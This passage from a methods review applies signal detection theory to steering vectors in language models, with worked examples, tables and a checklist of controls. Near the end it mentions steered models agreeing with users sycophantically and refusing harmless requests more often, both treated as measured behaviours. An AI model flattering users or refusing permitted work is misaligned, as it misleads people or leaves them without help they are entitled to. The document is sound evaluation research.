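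Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, turned the idea into a formal test. They built one vector for Kantian ethics (judging an act by the rule it follows) and one for utilitarianism (judging an act by the welfare it produces). They computed each vector from the difference between an instruction to apply that framework and a neutral instruction. A language model scored every steered answer from 0 to 1 for its use of each framework.

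Written instructions clearly separated the frameworks, raising one score and lowering the other, but the vectors changed both scores by similar amounts. In all three models, the average advantage of the correct vector over its rival was less than 1/12, the smallest difference the researchers considered useful. Some pairs of vectors produced identical answers.

The two vectors were alike because both contained a general request to apply some ethical framework. Only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length distinguished one framework from the other. A random vector contains no such request, so finding a larger effect than a random vector's could not have revealed the problem. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, built the same way, did move answers in different directions, so steering can pass the test.

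### Control questions and mirrored cases

Detecting a vector that makes the model diagnose pneumonia in every X-ray requires asking the same question about healthy patients' X-rays. Control questions on other topics and counterbalanced answers would not reveal it.

Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison for sycophancy. For each of 64 facts, they wrote one prompt in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, which is the result a study of sycophancy would normally report. In three of the four, it also lowered that score when the user was right. A general tendency to contradict the user would produce this pattern.

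The apparent tendency to contradict the user depended on how the researchers measured it. Three human raters judged DeepSeek-V2-Lite's own replies and found that steering increased the share that were factually correct by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong, with no clear loss when the user was right.

### An order of checks for a binary task

Checks that need only one or two extra runs are a better starting point than random directions, which many studies mainly rely on. Random directions need many runs and can't rule out an answer offset.

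1. Choose the layer and strength on separate items. On the test items, which should include cases where "Yes" is right and cases where it is wrong, record the margins and the option mass without steering.
2. Steer the model and compare the AUC before and after. If it hasn't changed and wasn't already near 1, there is no evidence that the model separates the cases better, whatever happened to accuracy. If it was near 1, calculate d' from the margins instead.
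3. Reverse the vector. If both directions move the margins the same way, suspect disruption.
4. Keep the vector fixed, swap the answer letters and reverse the wording of the question. An effect that follows the letter or the word "Yes" is not about the content.
5. Ask control questions whose starting margins match those of the target questions, and compare the changes in margin.
6. Repeat the tests with a pure yes/no vector and a vector for a rival concept. The original vector should do something that neither of them does.
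7. Compare the vector with random directions matched on off-target KL, using at least 100 for a single test at the 1% level. Make the comparison on the change in AUC or on the difference in differences between margins, because a "yes" vector would win on the raw margin.

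## When does signal detection analysis itself mislead?

Several of these checks rely on d', c or the AUC, which can also mislead. Moving only the threshold can change d', and c can stay the same even when the threshold has moved a long way. In many experiments the model writes its answers freely, so there are no false alarms to count.

### Unequal spreads

Cacioli had three language models answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures. The evidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer. Correct answers counted as signal and wrong answers as noise. The z-ROC slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84, so the average log-probability varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones. Cacioli suggests that models know some correct answers well and others only barely, while their wrong answers tend to be middling guesses.

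If the slope is s, lowering the threshold by one standard deviation of the noise group raises z(false-alarm rate) by 1 and z(hit rate) by s. This changes d' by s − 1 and c by −(1 + s)/2, so

change in d' = 2(1 − s)/(1 + s) × change in c

A steering vector that only lowered c by 1 would therefore seem to reduce d' by 0.63 at a slope of 0.52, and by 0.17 at a slope of 0.84. The table shows two hypothetical models with these slopes, both with a d_a of 1.5 and an AUC of 0.86 at every threshold.

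| False-alarm rate | Hit rate, slope 0.52 | d', slope 0.52 | Hit rate, slope 0.84 | d', slope 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.63 | 1.99 | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 0.20 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 0.75 | 1.52 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.92 | 1.39 |

If steering moved the first model from the top row to the bottom row, a researcher using d' would wrongly report a 40% loss of sensitivity. The AUC avoids this mistake, but it is the same for both models even though the first catches more signals when false alarms are rare and the second catches more when they are common.

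Estimates of the slope can be fragile. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reanalysed the same answers after finding that the automatic scorer had marked many long but correct answers as wrong. The new analysis also grouped scores into eight bins with equal numbers of answers instead of 20 bins of equal width.

| Model, at temperature 1 | Slope, first study | Slope, new bins | Slope, new bins and corrected labels |
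|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 0.78 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Most of the change came before the labels were corrected, so the bins are the more likely cause. Equal-width bins can leave very few answers at the extremes, and those few strongly influence the fitted line. For the base model, the slope went from below 1 to above 1, which would reverse the direction of the error in d'.

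Researchers can't use a slope estimated in one analysis to correct d' in another. If they have a margin for every item, they can use those margins to estimate the slope and to calculate the AUC without binning.

### When the intervention changes the items

Temperature divides the logits before the model samples a token. On a yes-or-no question, this only divides the margin, so the AUC of the margins stays the same. In classic experiments, changing the rewards leaves people's sensitivity unchanged. Cacioli tested whether changing the temperature also leaves sensitivity unchanged when models write their own answers.

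As the temperature increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the AUC rose by 0.071 to 0.146 in all six combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, the Llama base model's AUC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

Temperature changes which answers the model gives, and so which trials count as signal and which as noise. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right at a low temperature, and a correct answer has the higher score in 75% of comparisons with a wrong one. The AUC is 0.75. At a higher temperature, the model gives improbable wrong answers to 20 of the questions it used to get right, chosen at random, and these answers score below every correct one. The AUC against the 40 old errors is still 0.75, and against the 20 new ones it is 1, so the overall AUC is

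(40 × 0.75 + 20 × 1) / 60 = 0.83

Accuracy has fallen to 40%. The model knows no more than before, but its mistakes are easier to spot.

The reanalysis instead measured the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the scores remove. In three of the four models it covered, this share stayed almost flat as temperature rose and accuracy fell. The size of the apparent gain in sensitivity therefore depends partly on the measure.

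Instructions did not shift the criterion alone either. When Cacioli told the two instruction-tuned models to be conservative, the criterion c changed by at most 0.11, but sensitivity (d_a) fell by 0.11 to 0.25. The models also began refusing 8 to 11% of the questions.

Steering can cause the same problem whenever researchers score text that the steered model has written. They can avoid it by measuring the log-probability of a fixed set of answers before and after steering, but the result then depends heavily on which wrong answers they choose. Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of fixed correct answers with those of the models' own errors and found a d_a of about 0 in most conditions, because the errors were fluent enough to score as high as the correct answers. With randomly chosen wrong answers, d_a was between 1.7 and 3.4.

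### Base rates and saturated answers

*Represented but misread* changes the criterion (c) without changing the items. Six base language models and their post-trained versions judged whether a person or an AI wrote each German text. One sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. This sentence contains no information about any particular text, so it should affect c but not sensitivity (d').

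The table compares the 20% and 80% prompts. A comparison is saturated if a model gave the same answer to nearly every text under either prompt.

| | All 72 comparisons | The 14 unsaturated comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| c changed | 48 | 14 |
| c changed reliably | 42 | 14 |
| d' changed reliably | 28 | 3 |
| Average size of the change in d' | 0.14 | 0.10 |

If d' had never changed, about four of 72 comparisons would still have shown a reliable change by chance with 95% intervals, and fewer than one of 14. The observed changes in d' were too common to be mostly chance, but they had no consistent direction, and most occurred where the answers were saturated.

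When a model's answers are saturated, its threshold can move a lot without changing c, because c depends only on the answers. In one of the datasets, 239 texts came from an AI and 61 from people. If a model answers "human" to all of them, the log-linear correction gives a c of 2.64, whether the average log-odds of "AI" are −1 or −10.

*Represented but misread* calculates d' from the AUC of the log-odds, so d' can change even when the model's answers don't. The result can look like a change in sensitivity with no change in bias, even if the log-odds of every text have moved far towards "AI". Calculating d' from the answers would be worse, because the correction alone would produce a d' of −0.46 for the model that always answers "human".

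A d' based on the AUC also saturates, but only when the model orders nearly all the texts correctly. With 100 texts in each group, it reaches its maximum of 3.64 at an AUC of 0.995, and further improvement does not change it.

Saturation does not explain why a sentence about base rates would affect d' at all. One possible reason is that the sentence shifted the log-odds by different amounts for different texts. In the base models, changing the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the log-odds by nearly the same amount for every text, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.33. After post-training, the standard deviation was as high as 3.14, which is large enough that the shift can change the order of the texts.

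Swapping the order of the two answer options also changed d' by 0.16 on average. A steering effect of 0.16 on d' would therefore be no larger than the effect of an irrelevant change to the prompt. Researchers can measure this variation in their own model by steering it under several equivalent prompts.

Some models had a d' well below zero, which no response bias can explain. After post-training, Qwen3-8B had a d' of −1.01 on newspaper texts, so it generally gave higher log-odds of "AI" to human texts than to AI texts.

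### A biased threshold or biased evidence?

Researchers often treat a change in c as a change in how someone decides, and a change in d' as a change in what they perceive. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, by Witt, Taylor and colleagues, shows that a change in c can also come from a change in perception. The paper uses the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards.

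Suppose an observer has to call lines of 5 cm "short" and lines of 7 cm "long". The perceived length varies with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and the observer says "long" when it is above 6 cm. The first biased observer in the table sees every line as 0.8 cm longer than it is. The second sees the lines without this shift but says "long" when the perceived length is above 5.2 cm.

| Observer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
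|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Lines look 0.8 cm longer | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Threshold 0.8 cm lower | 0.93 | 0.43 | 1.67 | −0.67 |

A biased observer whose threshold has moved can give the same answers as one whose distributions have moved, so no calculation from those answers can distinguish them. The criterion c changes in both cases.

The result holds only if the illusion adds or subtracts a fixed length. If outward tails instead made every line look 13% longer and inward tails 13% shorter, the perceived difference in length between the lines would also change. With the same standard deviation, d' would be 1.88 with outward tails and 1.45 with inward ones.

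Witt and colleagues found the mistaken inference in several published studies. In one illusion, two beeps make a single flash of light look like two, and other experiments give good evidence that people really see the second flash. Yet d' was nearly the same with one beep (about 0.83) as with two (about 0.73), while c, calculated with the usual formula, fell from 0.62 to −1.04.

Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which the signal is absent on some trials. A perceptual bias can then affect only the signal trials, and they argue that it will change d' but not c. It does change d', but it also changes c, because c is measured from the midpoint between the noise and signal distributions, and that midpoint moves when the signal distribution does.

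The exception also assumes that a response bias affects both kinds of trial. That may not be true in concept injection, because the injection itself can cause the bias.

### More data can strengthen a wrong conclusion

Larger samples make a measure of bias more precise, but it still doesn't measure sensitivity. Suppose a model has a d' of 1 with and without steering, and steering raises c from 0 to 1. Accuracy then falls from 69% to 62% on a test where half the right answers are "yes". The table shows how often a standard significance test at the 5% level would detect this difference if the two conditions used separate questions.

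| Questions per condition | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 100 | 22% |
| 500 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

The fall in accuracy is real, and replications will confirm it. If researchers interpret it as a loss of sensitivity, each replication will make them more confident in a false conclusion. Switching to d' doesn't solve the problem if the spreads are unequal, because the false 40% loss in the earlier example would also become statistically significant in a large enough sample.

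Research on police line-ups shows how far such a mistake can spread. Psychologists compared showing witnesses all the suspects together with showing them one at a time, using the rate of correct identifications divided by the rate of false ones. Steblay, Dysart and Wells (2011) pooled 72 tests with 13,143 participants and found a ratio of 7.72 when suspects were shown one at a time and 5.78 when they were shown together. By 2013, about a third of US police forces were showing suspects one at a time.

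The ratio of correct to false identifications rises when witnesses become more accurate, but it also rises when they become more reluctant to choose anyone. With d' fixed at 1, raising c from 0 to 1 increases the ratio from 2.24 to 4.62. Later studies with 5,411 participants in total compared ROC curves. None found that witnesses were more accurate when they saw lineup members one at a time rather than together, and all found signs that they were less accurate.

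Language model benchmarks take little effort to enlarge, so narrow confidence intervals are easy to get. Before collecting more data, it is worth checking whether the results with and without steering lie on the same ROC curve.

### When the threshold is the target

A criterion shift is a confound for someone who wants a model to recognise pneumonia better. But Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion deliberately, to control how readily models act, and Zhou calls the fear-steered earthquake model a "criterion lever". A criterion shift can also come from a specific mechanism. For example, part of a model might set how much evidence the model needs before it recommends a risky action. Changing that part would alter c without changing the AUC, but the effect would not be a preference for the word "Yes".

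The criterion c can't identify the source of a bias, so researchers need to ask other questions about the same case. For a building damaged by an earthquake, three kinds of shift should each change the margin of "Yes" over "No" differently.

| Question | Preference for "Yes" | More damage perceived everywhere | More caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the building unsafe? | Up | Up | Up |
| Is the building safe to enter? | Up | Down | Down |
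| Are there cracks in the walls? | Up | Up | No change |
| Is the building made of brick? | Up | No change | No change |

Zhou's results partly fit the middle column, because steering worked mainly through the damage description. But subtracting the fear vector also made the descriptions more severe. The random vector lowered c about 30% as much as the fear vector did, so any disturbance may produce some of the shift.

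To support a claim about readiness to act, a study needs reversed wordings, tests in formats without "Yes" and "No", a comparison with random directions, and evidence that sensitivity stayed the same. Dong and colleagues provided all four and found only a small shift beyond a preference for "Yes".

A model's criterion (c) on Dong and colleagues' test did not consistently predict its c on other benchmarks. Models may therefore have different thresholds for different kinds of action, rather than a general readiness to act.

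Concluding that an effect is only a criterion shift requires evidence that sensitivity is unchanged. A non-significant change in AUC is not enough, because it may only mean that the study was small. The whole confidence interval for the change has to lie within a limit set in advance. Cacioli used simulations to set such a limit, counting changes in AUC of up to 0.016 as no change. With 100 items in each group and an AUC of 0.8, the standard error of a single AUC is about 0.03. Using the same items before and after steering makes the estimated difference more precise, but a study of that size may still be too small.

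Before calling the effect an answer offset, researchers should also check that adding one constant to the unsteered margins reproduces each item's steered margin, not just the average.

### Text without false alarms

A model that answers factual questions in its own words always gives some answer, so there are no trials without a signal. For this reason, Cacioli dropped the ratio of meta-d' to d', which psychologists commonly use to compare how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy with how well they make the underlying decision. The ratio requires a decision between two options. With open-ended answers, meta-d' and d' are both calculated from the same table of confidence and correctness, which forces the ratio close to 1. The remaining differences between models followed their z-ROC slopes almost perfectly.

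One alternative is an ROC curve for confidence. The hit rate is the share of correct answers above a given confidence, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers above it. In Cacioli's four models, the area under this curve was between 0.76 and 0.85.

Another is the information measure from the temperature comparison:

normalised information = (information that confidence gives about correctness) / (uncertainty about correctness)

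Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, so the uncertainty about whether each answer is right is 1 bit. If 40 of the 50 most confident answers are right and 10 of the other 50 are, the remaining uncertainty is 0.72 bits. Confidence has removed 0.28 bits, for a score of 0.28. The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30.

Both methods measure the model's confidence. For a behaviour such as refusal, researchers can create the missing cases by adding prompts where the behaviour would be wrong.

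| Behaviour | Hit | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Refuses a harmful request | Refuses a harmless request |
| Admitting ignorance | Says it doesn't know when the question has no answer | Says it doesn't know when the question has a known answer |
| Correcting the user | Contradicts a user who is wrong | Contradicts a user who is right |

Suppose steering raises refusals of harmful requests from 60% to 90%, and refusals of harmless ones from 5% to 32%. A test with only harmful requests would show a large improvement. Testing both kinds shows that d' falls from 1.90 to 1.75 and c from 0.70 to −0.41, so the model refuses more but doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones any better. If raters score each reply on a scale instead of labelling it as a refusal or not, researchers can draw an ROC curve.

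The scorer, whether a person or a program, also has a threshold for counting a reply as correct. Cacioli's original scorer missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, mainly because the models differed in how much they wrote. An earlier version of the analysis had found a perfect inverse ranking between a model's accuracy and how informative its confidence was. After the scoring was corrected, the rank correlation was −0.80 on one dataset and 0 on the other.

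If steering makes replies longer, a scorer affected by length could show a fall in accuracy even when the content is just as good. People should therefore also check samples of steered and unsteered replies, without knowing which are which.
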